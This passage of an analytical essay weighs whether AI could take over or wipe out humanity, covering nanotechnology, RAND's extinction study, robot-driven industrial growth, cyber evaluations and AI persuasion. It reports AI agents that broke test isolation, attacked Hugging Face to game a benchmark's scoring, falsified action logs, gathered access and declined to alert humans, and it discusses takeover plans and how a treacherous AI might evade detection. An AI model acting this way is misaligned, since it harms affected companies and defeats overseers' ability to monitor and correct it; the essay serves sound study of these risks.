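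The same blogger has a more general objection, similar to Smalley's. Without liquid, the parts of a tiny machine would stick together. In liquid at ordinary temperatures, floppy molecules such as enzymes shake so violently that a rigid arm couldn't place anything accurately with them. And a machine that needed enzymes to get its energy and ingredients would be a cell with extra equipment that would only slow its growth.

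Critics reply that this argument covers only one change at a time, while a clever design might combine many changes. For example, living cells could do the growing and make harder machinery for special jobs. Bacteria can double in twenty minutes when they have enough food, so there may be little need to improve on them.

A hybrid like this would probably be enough for Yudkowsky's argument, in which the AI needs only some way to manage without human workers. He has suggested that altered algae might build its computers. This plan doesn't require diamond, but nobody knows how to get a living cell to make a computer. Smalley's list of things that biology can't make, which included silicon crystals and copper, is still a fair summary of the difficulty.

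### A path through proteins

Drexler's 1981 paper proposed that engineers first design proteins that worked as simple machines, then use those to build machines from tougher materials, and continue until they had a factory. The plan stalled because designing a new protein turned out to be extremely hard.

In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler argues that AI has removed this obstacle. Systems newer than AlphaFold can propose a protein that should fold into a chosen shape. In 2022 the laboratory of David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design, reported proteins that fit together as an axle inside a ring. The parts could sit at different angles to one another, as in a simple machine, but they had no motor to turn them.

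This gives proponents a better route than the one through diamond surfaces, because laboratories can already order proteins made to their own designs. But it is only the first stage, and Drexler writes that the chain of developments "remains long" and runs through several more generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the slowest part and AI to determine the pace of progress, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

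But he draws a different lesson from it. He says readers can set molecular machines aside for most purposes, because AI will have broadly similar effects through better robots, more factories and automated research. Although he did more than anyone else to make nanotechnology famous, he considers it less important to the future of AI than many people who worry about doom do.

### How long would the experiments take?

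Even if molecular machines are possible, somebody has to do the laboratory work. Suppose that a share *p* of a project's time goes on thinking and the rest on experiments. If an AI thinks *s* times as fast as people but the experiments take as long as before, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence on existing hardware could run at least 10,000 times as fast as a human mind. If *s* is 10,000, a project that would take people ten years speeds up as follows.

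| Share of the time spent thinking | Speed-up | Ten years becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 5 years |
| 90% | 10 times | 1 year |
| 99% | 99 times | about 5 weeks |
| 99.9% | 909 times | about 4 days |

The result depends almost entirely on *p*. If the AI thought a million times as fast as people, the speed-up when *p* is 99% would only rise from 99 to 100. People who agree on how fast a superintelligence would think can therefore still disagree about whether it would need a month or several years.

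Simulation doesn't fit neatly into either share. The exact equations for the behaviour of electrons are too hard to solve for all but the smallest systems, so scientists use approximations, and a good simulation can still occupy a supercomputer for days or weeks. An AI that thinks quickly would also have to wait for the supercomputer unless it found a better method, which it sometimes might. AlphaFold predicts many protein shapes correctly without simulating how the protein folds, but it learned from a vast collection of shapes measured in laboratories, and no such collection exists for molecular factories.

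The formula also assumes that the experiments stay the same, which proponents think is a mistake. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another part of the book's supplement, argues, much as Yudkowsky does with his civilisation in a box, that geniuses running at 10,000 times our speed would work on whatever kept them waiting.

They could cut the waiting by running experiments in parallel and by choosing them well. A thousand one-day experiments take nearly three years if each depends on the one before, but only a day if a thousand machines can run them side by side. If each test can rule out half of the remaining possibilities, ten tests are enough to find the right one among a thousand.

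If the AI also cuts laboratory time to a tenth, a ten-year project that is 90% thinking takes about five weeks instead of a year. In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined an AI getting molecular machines in about a week. To do that, it would have to cut laboratory time by a factor of about 55, or about 440 if the project would take people 60 years.

The supplement uses the Human Genome Project as its example of people shrinking a bottleneck. Planners expected the project to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. This shows that people can speed up slow work while doing it, but the project still took thirteen years. Laboratories can now read a person's genome within a day. That improvement is far greater than a factor of 440, and it came from new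 machines that companies spent many more years inventing and building.

Parallel experiments also need a lot of equipment. An AI that wanted a thousand of the microscopes that Moriarty's team used would have to buy them or have them built, and somebody would have to prepare the samples and repair the machines. Robots could do some of this work, but the AI would first need to get the robots. It could use molecular machines to help invent better ones only in the later stages.

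Good judgement about which test to run also helps most when the AI knows the possibilities. Moriarty's team ran into a problem that wasn't on the theorists' list. More intelligence should make such surprises less common, and a designer can allow for others by leaving wide margins for error. The two sides disagree mainly about how far this would reduce the number of experiments, and neither has much evidence.

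In an online debate about the 60-year guess, one participant argued that a galaxy full of superintelligences could surely invent molecular machines, and that a million of them on Earth could probably do it in a year, since the difference was only one of degree. The person who made the guess replied that a galaxy has room for planets full of automated laboratories and the Earth doesn't. Building enough laboratories might alone take more than a year. Molecular machines could also explain an AI takeover only if the laboratories were built and the machines invented before it happened.

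The other side answered that people in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss flying machines. They would have judged from the slow progress of their own time and guessed that such machines were thousands of years away. This is a fair warning about the 60-year guess, but it doesn't support a guess of one year, and the author pointed out that anyone in 1600 who said flying machines were at least a century off would have been right.

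### Estimating the development time

According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), people who expect a leap have tried hard to estimate how capable AI will become but have done much less to estimate how difficult particular inventions are. The essay quotes Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a year or two after a vast population of superhuman AI agents appears, they will probably have technologies such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it had automated AI research, but doesn't think anyone has shown that the inventions would follow in a year or two.

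It proposes that some researchers pick one technology, define it precisely, and estimate how long an AI would take to develop it. The estimate would rest on explicit assumptions about the AI, such as how many copies there are, how fast they think and what machines they control. By changing the assumptions, the researchers could see which ones matter. Epoch AI knows of only one public example, Damon Binder's study of how quickly robots could expand solar power.

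Even if economic forecasts correctly predicted that AI would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, we wouldn't know whether AI could build a molecular factory. Comparisons with nature don't help much either. Fruit fly populations can double in days, which shows that physical things can multiply quickly, but not that an AI's machines would.

Epoch AI answers the objection that nobody can predict technology so far ahead by noting that people have sometimes done it. Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there, and Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it chose these examples because they succeeded. The examples also show only that people can work out in advance that a technology is possible. Predicting how long it will take is harder, as the Nanofactory Collaboration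 found.

A superintelligence might also do things that no human analyst would think of. Epoch AI suggests avoiding this problem by studying a weaker case, a billion AIs that are each as good as the best human experts at nearly every mental task. If they could build molecular machines within a few years, a billion smarter AIs surely could too.

That result would help the proponents, but it would also mean the technological leap doesn't require a superintelligence. A large enough population of AIs at the level of human experts could make it, and the danger would come earlier than in Yudkowsky and Soares's story.

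If the billion experts needed forty years, a superintelligence might still be quicker, but people who argue this would have to say which of the slow steps it could skip, and how. At the moment they can answer every doubt about experiments by saying that a superintelligence would be clever enough to need fewer, while critics can dismiss any calculation because experiments often give unexpected results. A list of steps, with a rough time for each, would give both sides something more definite to argue about. It would also show what equipment an AI would have to buy, borrow or steal, and where people might catch it doing so.

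## Whether existing technology could end humanity and leave AI running

If molecular machines are impossible or take decades to develop, an AI trying to wipe out humanity would have to use weapons and factories that humans already know how to build. Its weapons would have to reach everyone on Earth, and it would then have to keep its power stations and computers running without people to maintain them.

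In 2025 three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. The researchers then looked for a scenario that would prove them wrong. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they counted the collapse of civilisation only if nobody survived it.

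One convincing scenario would refute this hypothesis, but failed scenarios can't confirm it, because the next one might work. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis easy to defend. A plan with a 5% chance of killing everyone wouldn't be conclusive, so it wouldn't count as a refutation, though most people would want to know about the risk.

### Nuclear war, disease and heat

Nine countries together own more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Even if an AI launched them all, Vermeer and his colleagues think some people would most likely survive. There are too few warheads to hit everyone directly or contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. That comparison is only mildly reassuring, because the meteor killed off about three quarters of all species. But unlike the dinosaurs, people can store food and grow it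 indoors.

The conclusion also applies only to existing weapons. In a panel discussion reported by The Debrief, Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, agreed that today's weapons probably could not cause extinction, but added that a country could apparently build an arsenal that might.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes RAND's full report at length and lists three ways AI might lead to nuclear war. A government could give AI a role in launch decisions, AI could deceive leaders with propaganda or false data, or it could break into the weapons systems. The RAND team found "no plausible way" for any of these to cause human extinction, though each could kill a great many people.

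The researchers took disease more seriously. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. To leave only 4,000, a disease would have to spare about one person in two million. The researchers thought that engineered diseases could probably kill nearly everyone they infected. But some communities would cut themselves off, and the AI would need another way to reach them. The researchers didn't rule out extinction, but they couldn't tell whether it was likely.

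Having 800,000 survivors is less comforting if they are spread evenly across the world's population. A city of a million people would have a hundred survivors, and most villages would have none. An island of 5,000 people that the disease never reached might have a better chance of rebuilding than far more strangers scattered across several continents.

The last case is deliberate warming with manufactured gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. People could move towards the poles if AI only made ordinary climate change worse, but enough of these gases would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. According to The Sociable, the RAND report calls this scenario "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". But it would take hundreds of millions of tonnes of gas, and somebody would have to make it without inspectors, suppliers or the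 scientists who monitor the atmosphere noticing in time. The researchers also say it is unclear what AI would contribute.

They add that an attacker might combine several methods, and that the survivors of one catastrophe could be too few and too weak to get through the next, even a natural one. Studying each danger separately may therefore make extinction look harder than it is. Even so, the report gives good reason to reject the idea that a hostile AI could easily kill everyone with today's technology.

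### What the AI would need

Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause extinction:

1. the aim of killing everyone;
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
4. the ability to carry on without people, because it would still have to find the last survivors after society had collapsed.

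He thinks the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing, but that somebody might plausibly create an AI with all of them, perhaps by accident. He still opposes stopping AI development, because people want its benefits and the danger is very uncertain. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases, watch for new diseases and fund safety research, all of which would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone.

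The four requirements could be met together, so they may not act as separate safeguards. An AI that ran a fully automated economy would control the chemical plants, could manage without human workers, and would have much less need to persuade anyone.

The first requirement is also open to doubt. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to die as a side effect of a superintelligence's industry, whereas Vermeer says none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. Both claims could be true, because someone has to aim a weapon, while a spreading industry could kill people without being aimed at them. But that industry would have to be enormous, and people would have to be unable to stop it.

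### Would the AI have to hurry?

A group of critics who work on existential risk objected that RAND had studied only three weapons, and that a superintelligence might use something else. This is the chess argument again, with the same strengths and weaknesses.

The critics' better objection is that an AI could take control without first killing everyone. Conquerors seldom kill everyone they conquer. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 of the Netherlands' some 9 million inhabitants, and the country surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then kill the survivors by any method, taking as long as it liked. The critics conclude that the danger is losing control, and that RAND's calculations of how many people a weapon would kill hardly matter.

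If control has been lost for good, they are right. A remote community can survive a pandemic by closing its harbour for two years, but that wouldn't protect it from an AI with centuries to search. The AI would also no longer have to work in secret.

We can learn little from the Dutch example about how an AI could get that far. Destroying Rotterdam was so effective because Germany already had an army in the country and could bomb other cities next. If an AI with no army killed 1,150 people, it might only convince everyone else to switch it off. The occupation was also temporary, and it relied on Dutch workers, which gave the Dutch some power over their occupiers. In September 1944 the railway workers went on strike to help the Allies. The Germans responded by bringing in their own staff to run the trains they needed and blocking food supplies, and about 20,000 people died in the famine that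 winter.

The critics' argument therefore depends on showing how people would lose control and why they couldn't regain it. They suggest that an AI could manipulate media, hack banks and hire helpers, but admit that this is speculative. RAND's study doesn't refute this argument, because it hardly discusses a takeover that leaves most people alive. An AI could probably kill everyone once it had lasting control, but would find it very difficult to gain control that way.

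### Robots instead of nanotechnology

Even an AI in control would have a reason to keep people alive if it needed them. The RAND researchers point out that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risk, makes AI's need for robotic infrastructure central to his argument in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. He considers molecular machines the best way to get that infrastructure, because people could see ordinary factories going up and bomb them.

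Turchin then imagines a world in which molecular machines don't work and no AI can have an IQ above 1,000. An AI takes power in one country, perhaps as the secret adviser to a politician or through a military coup. It rules through human puppets so that nobody abroad finds out. It then has robots build more robots until they can do everything people do. He guesses this might take about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. Finally, the AI attacks the rest of the world with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drones.

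An IQ of 1,000 is not clearly defined, but it allows for an AI far cleverer than any human, so Turchin has removed the leap in technology more completely than the leap in intelligence. He also accepts that the plan would be risky. The robot economy would have to grow to roughly the size of the present world economy, which would be hard to hide even if much of it were underground. Like the secure base that Karnofsky describes, it would be most vulnerable while it was growing, and other AIs could use that time to take over other countries.

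He allows two cases in which an AI wouldn't need robots. It could rule the world by forcing people to work for it, which would be permanent disempowerment if it lasted. Or, if it didn't care about its own survival, it could kill everyone and then stop running. RAND's analysis makes the second case doubtful, since the AI might stop running before it had found the last survivors.

### How long would the machines last?

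Two people argued online about whether an AI without exotic nanotechnology could kill off humanity first and build its own industry later. One thought a superintelligence could steal money, break into computers and get people to work for it within days or weeks, then kill humanity with disease and rebuild. The other replied that robots and chips depend on long supply chains, and that the AI would run out of electricity before it had built anything, because power grids would fail within days of a collapse and generators would break down within weeks or months. This sceptic expected an AI that hadn't automated the economy beforehand to need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots.

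The first person then simplified the question by supposing that everyone on Earth dropped dead, leaving an AI as clever as John von Neumann running on a single chip, with a solar panel and two robots it controlled. Solar panels last about 30 years, and chips can last for decades if they stay cool and clean. The AI could collect chips from nearby houses, and later hundreds of millions more from data centres, and use them to run copies of itself. The robots could repair each other. They might need a very long time to learn to make new chips, but nobody would interrupt them. They could also use a simpler method than today's factories, and make up for its slowness by filling huge warehouses with machines.

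The sceptic had overlooked that solar panels work without the grid, and conceded that such an AI could slowly rebuild industry from nothing.

Solar panels and batteries could at least supply the electricity to keep an AI chip running. A powerful chip draws about 700 watts, and a 400-watt panel produces perhaps 80 watts on average over day and night, so one chip would need about nine panels and some batteries. Many houses have more panels than that on the roof.

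Replacing the robots is a bigger problem. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* argues that the smallest technological system able to reproduce itself is the entire economy, because every machine contains parts that other machines made. Robots could do without suppliers for a while by scavenging parts from the shops and warehouses of a dead civilisation. But each robot must still build more than one replacement, on average, before it breaks down beyond repair. If a robot lasts six months and takes four months to build another, it leaves 1.5 successors on average, and the population grows. If the work takes eight months, it leaves 0.75, and the robots die out. With only two robots at the start, one bad accident could end the project.

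The thought experiment also assumes that all the people are already gone. RAND's researchers expect most catastrophes to leave survivors. A few angry survivors could easily destroy two robots and the panels on a roof, so a slow recovery is safe for an AI only if nobody is left to interfere with it.

The sceptic conceded the point about solar power but still thought the time needed to automate the economy was important, because people could use it to detect and contain a hostile AI.

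### Waiting for people to build the robots

An AI could avoid these risks by waiting until people had automated the economy for their own reasons. This happens in one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025. *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by one of them on Astral Codex Ten, describes AI passing human level in mid-2027 and becoming superintelligent by early 2028. In the scenario, the United States and China race each other, neglect safety, and automate most of the economy by about 2029 despite public objections.

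In the forecasters' "race" ending, the American government uses its superintelligent AI to build factories and robots as fast as possible. The AI has its own goals, but it doesn't need to seize anything because people are already building what it wants. It uses its skill at planning and persuasion to keep the work running smoothly and discredit people who object. By 2029, leaders and managers only pretend to do their jobs, and many people live in luxury on a basic income. Everyone knows the AIs could overpower them, but people trust the AIs more with each week that passes without treachery. Once there are enough robots, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon and continues building.

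This is a good answer to the objection that AI needs human industry. It meets all of RAND's requirements, and people supply the most difficult one.

It is less obvious how much of the ending depends on superintelligence. Companies would want to build capable robots even if the AI running them were no smarter than people, and human-level AI might be able to manage the resulting factories. A superintelligence would speed up the building and could more easily hide its intentions throughout.

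The hiding matters because people in the story come to trust the AI through its good behaviour. A treacherous AI that never makes a mistake behaves exactly as an honest one would until the robots are ready, so people learn nothing from a hundred weeks without incident. But if a treacherous AI has a 2% chance each week of giving itself away, it has only a 13% chance of getting through a hundred weeks unnoticed. Someone who initially thought treachery and honesty equally likely should, after a hundred weeks without incident, put the chance of treachery at about 12%. With less capable AI, a long period of good behaviour would therefore be real evidence of honesty, as long as people were looking for mistakes and would recognise one.

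### How quickly could the machines multiply?

The forecasters allow only a year or two between superintelligence and a largely automated economy. Damon Binder, a physicist at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimates from statistics on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year without any new inventions (*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, AI Frontiers, 2026).

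Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* gives a similar estimate for robot factories that use today's physical technology. It also forecasts an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers, who still operate the machines, and physical output rises about tenfold within a few years. Both estimates are far above the present rate of growth, since the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

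Binder looks at faster growth in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, concentrating on electricity because it limits growth more than any other part of the economy in his model. If a solar panel takes 100 units of energy to make and produces 10 a day, it needs ten days to generate the energy used to make it, so a system of such panels can't reproduce itself any faster. Today's solar panels need about a year, mostly because manufacturers build them to survive 25 years outdoors.

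Binder's solar panels would last only one year. They are thin sheets of plastic film with a light-absorbing layer inside, which robots would roll out across the ground and fasten with steel staples. They would take 10.4 days to generate as much energy as it takes to make the panels, batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line.

The factories that make all this need energy too. In a fast-growing economy most factories are new and have had little time to repay it, so their cost weighs more heavily as growth speeds up. If *g* is the daily growth rate, Binder's figures give

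*g* × (10.4 + 154*g*) = 1,

where 154*g* is the number of days that the factories add to the payback time. The answer is a *g* of about 0.054, so the system doubles every 13 days. Allowing for the time it takes to build the factories raises this to 16 days. With other designs and long delays in transport, Binder still gets doubling times of between about ten days and a month.

These limits on how fast the energy system could grow depend on generous assumptions. Binder assumes plenty of robot labour, which an AI would lack at the start. He also assumes a type of solar cell not yet used on a large scale, and batteries with a catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. He used Anthropic's Claude to estimate the factories' size and construction time, but the doubling time rose only to 32 days when he gave the factories as much equipment as today's have.

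The rest of the economy is a more serious limit than energy. In Binder's model of an automated economy using current technology, with factories running at full capacity, output could double in about seven months. Free energy would shorten the doubling time only to about five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder thinks chips, robots and vehicles could slow growth more than energy does because they need longer supply chains, though he finds their effect harder to estimate. An AI would need chips and robots to survive without people. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows that very fast growth is possible but reveals little about how likely it is.

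His figures also help test Turchin's scenario. A country that produces 1% of the world's output would have to double its economy between six and seven times to match the rest of the world. At one doubling a year, that would take nearly seven years of secret building, compared with Turchin's guess of about one. If everything could double in a month, as Binder's power system might, it would take about seven months. But a power system made of plastic sheets spread over the countryside would be visible from space, and one hidden underground would get no sunlight, so Turchin's AI probably couldn't build that fast in secret.

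The same figures show how people could die without any AI aiming to kill them, if solar panels took the land used for farming. Panels on all the world's land would supply about 330 times as much power as humanity uses now. If a solar industry already as large as today's whole energy supply doubled every year, it would reach that level in between eight and nine years. Some rare elements would run short much earlier, but Binder thinks engineers could replace at least some of them. There would be no room for farms long before panels covered all the land. People would have had several years to object by then, and their survival would depend on whether the machines still obeyed them.

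### Robots in 2026

Humanoid robots matter for these arguments because they could use tools and buildings designed for people. Companies are making many more of them than before, although estimates of the number differ. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counts about 19,100 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*. 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports a Chinese industry body's figure of more than 40,000 for China alone. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, the Chinese company AgiBot claims 43.1% of the world market with 9,700 robots, which implies a total of about 22,500.

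An ninh Thủ đô reports that over 70% of these robots now go to industrial and commercial customers, but that relatively few produce anything of economic value. The American company Figure's robots are among the better examples. La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* reports that they spent eleven months in a BMW factory in South Carolina and helped with more than 30,000 vehicles. Tesla has begun producing its Optimus robot and hopes to make 20,000 a week by late 2027. For now it is keeping them for its own tests, and Elon Musk has said that reliability is still a central obstacle.

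Price is less of an obstacle. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working day and night in place of somebody paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, or in about 24 weeks if it worked at a quarter of a person's speed. But this holds only if the robot can do the whole job without somebody standing by to step in, and today's robots have shown they can do that only in a narrow range of tasks.

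Smart Analytics Global expects companies to ship 60,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, so shipments would double about every 16 months. Even if shipments doubled every year, the total shipped wouldn't approach a billion until the end of 2039, and the world has more than three billion workers. An economy without people could manage with fewer robots, because much human work consists of feeding, housing, teaching and entertaining other people. It could also use the millions of robot arms already in factories. Nobody has a good estimate of how many robots would be enough, and the number could fall as robots became more capable.

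Stanciuc (2026), in *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide*, puts Chinese companies' share of humanoid robot production at about 97%, and credits cheap hardware, a deep supply chain and heavy state support. In late July 2026, the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots and their parts, citing national security and cybersecurity. Governments can still slow the spread of robots, but competition between them also gives each a reason to build more of its own.

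## What today's AI agents show about hacking, persuasion and coordination

Until robots can run an economy, AI systems that tried to take over would have to work through computers and people. RAND's researchers think such systems would need control of dangerous equipment and some human help, and Karnofsky's argument requires enormous numbers of them to act together. Researchers have tested how well AI breaks into networks, changes people's minds and guides beginners through laboratory work. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents attacked a real company, which gave researchers unplanned evidence about coordination.

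### A simulated network attack

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a test in which AI models try to hack a simulated company network. A complete attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

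A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. Ten attempts is a small sample, and if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least this far ahead by chance nearly one time in five. A second range provides better evidence of progress, because no model had completed it before and the newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

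Both ranges are easier than many real targets. The testers tell the model to attack and give it access to the network at the start. Nobody is watching for intruders, and the model loses nothing by setting off alarms. Detection matters a great deal in a takeover, because people can switch off an AI they catch early. If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting a defender, a model that never made a technical mistake would finish unnoticed only 19% of the time.

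The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but it can't say whether the model could break into well-defended ones. The institute is now building cyber ranges with active defenders.

The institute's shorter hacking tests are already too easy to show the limits of the best models. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of the tasks AI could reliably complete, measured by how long they take an expert, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted. But Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time, and the longest takes an expert only 12 hours.

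### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran tens of thousands of agents at once, each with its own task, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

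OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced the attack three days later without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own security alert did not come until 19 July, the day agents gained full control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected this to the Hugging Face attack the next day.

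METR attributes about 95% of the agents to an internal research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale. Neither is a superintelligence. METR's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to help read the records and found that it made mistakes a reasonable human researcher would mostly have avoided. The agents could do serious damage even though at least one of the models behind them was unreliable at ordinary analysis.

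### What the agents were trying to do

METR sent two of its staff to OpenAI for a total of six days, along with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They studied the agents' messages and the reasoning the agents wrote out before acting. They concluded that the attack's main aim was to learn how the test was scored.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from that group. Within hours, the agents could produce the expected answer to any task without solving it. But they had read a paper about the test and believed the scoring system would also check how they got the answer. They hoped private data at Hugging Face would reveal more about this check.

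OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they already had, so the attack gained them nothing.

METR considers stealing the answers a less important motive than this aim. Nothing in its findings suggests that the agents wanted lasting control over people. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as Fortune (2026) reported.

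METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest. It found that 97 had shown interest in the scoring system and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, but 66 had also shown a broader interest in shared equipment or login details. METR didn't check these classifications closely. If they are roughly right, many agents were gathering access because it might be useful later. An AI could gain a lot of power this way without valuing power for itself, and this is how writers such as Carlsmith expect power-seeking to begin.

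But the agents' interest in the attack seems to have had limits. One agent that coordinated much of the cheating sent others to look for a link between Hugging Face's computers and the test. After they found none, it appeared to lose interest, though METR notes that its run ended soon afterwards. An AI seeking power for its own sake would have had good reason to continue.

### How well they worked together

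The July agents cooperated with very little hesitation, although Karnofsky's critics doubted that AIs could trust one another enough to rebel. Of 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Some ran experiments whose results might help others, even though this would probably make them fail their own tasks. METR saw no sign of agents leaving the common work to their peers while pursuing their own tasks.

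The agents also understood messages so short that an outsider could understand little of them. METR suggests this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models doing similar work. This supports the idea that copies of one model could coordinate without much discussion.

But their trust was careless. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents set up signatures so that others could check who had sent their messages, but METR found one agent that acted on a signed message without checking the signature. OpenAI describes an agent that doubted whether it should run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then went ahead because another agent had posted "GO". A human who got onto the message board could probably have posted "STOP", so the commenter who asked whether people could infiltrate an AI conspiracy by pretending to be AIs had a good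 point.

The agents also got in one another's way. They overwrote shared files and ignored requests to pause, and one gave the rest about 40 seconds to object to its plan. The 700 agents were less than 700 times as effective as one, although METR believes that together they did some things no single agent could have done.

All these agents belonged to OpenAI, which had trained its models to work in teams on some tasks. The company thinks this training probably led them to start communicating without permission. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether one company's agents would conspire with another's, which Karnofsky's scenario requires if no single company has enough copies.

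It also gives reason to doubt that AI will protect people from other AI without specific instructions. Some agents refused to take part, and a few argued against particular tactics. But METR found only three to six that considered telling a human, and none did. Some wrote that reporting the problem wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it.

AI assigned to watch for trouble may do better. OpenAI already used a system that reads other models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but hadn't switched it on for this test. OpenAI later ran the system's current version on the test records and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

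The agents made this easy by seldom trying to hide from people, and they left tens of thousands of messages for investigators to read. They did develop ways to falsify the records of their own actions, hoping to fool the scoring system, and METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the records it examined. All of these were small, obvious tests. METR can't rule out that it missed subtler ones, partly because it relied so heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Agents that wanted to hide would have been harder to investigate, but they would also have had more trouble recruiting hundreds of strangers through an open message board.

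### Changing people's minds

An AI that needs human helpers has to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, then rated their agreement again.

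The human persuaders included 56 leading competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as AI's average.

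In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. They increased the average donation by about 7p, while AI increased it by about 21p.

AI's advantage came mostly from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. None of this requires a superhuman understanding of psychology, so an AI could become very persuasive without going far beyond human ability.

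AI's effect on participants' opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted them again five to ten months later. By then, the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

Giving away a few more pence is very different from betraying an employer or hiding a stolen computer. The participants were also paid volunteers, while strangers online can stop replying. But an AI might need only a few helpers. Suppose it contacted a million people and one in 10,000 agreed to do something illegal for it. It would then have 100 accomplices, even if its average effect on people was close to zero. The other 999,900 people would have a chance to report it. The experiments don't show how many people would help or how many would go to the police.

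Hackenburg and colleagues are more concerned about people using persuasive AI to gain influence. If both sides in an election used the same few models, the companies that own those models could tilt the result by choosing which positions the models argue for. This danger falls in the same category as coups and concentrated power.

### Help in the laboratory

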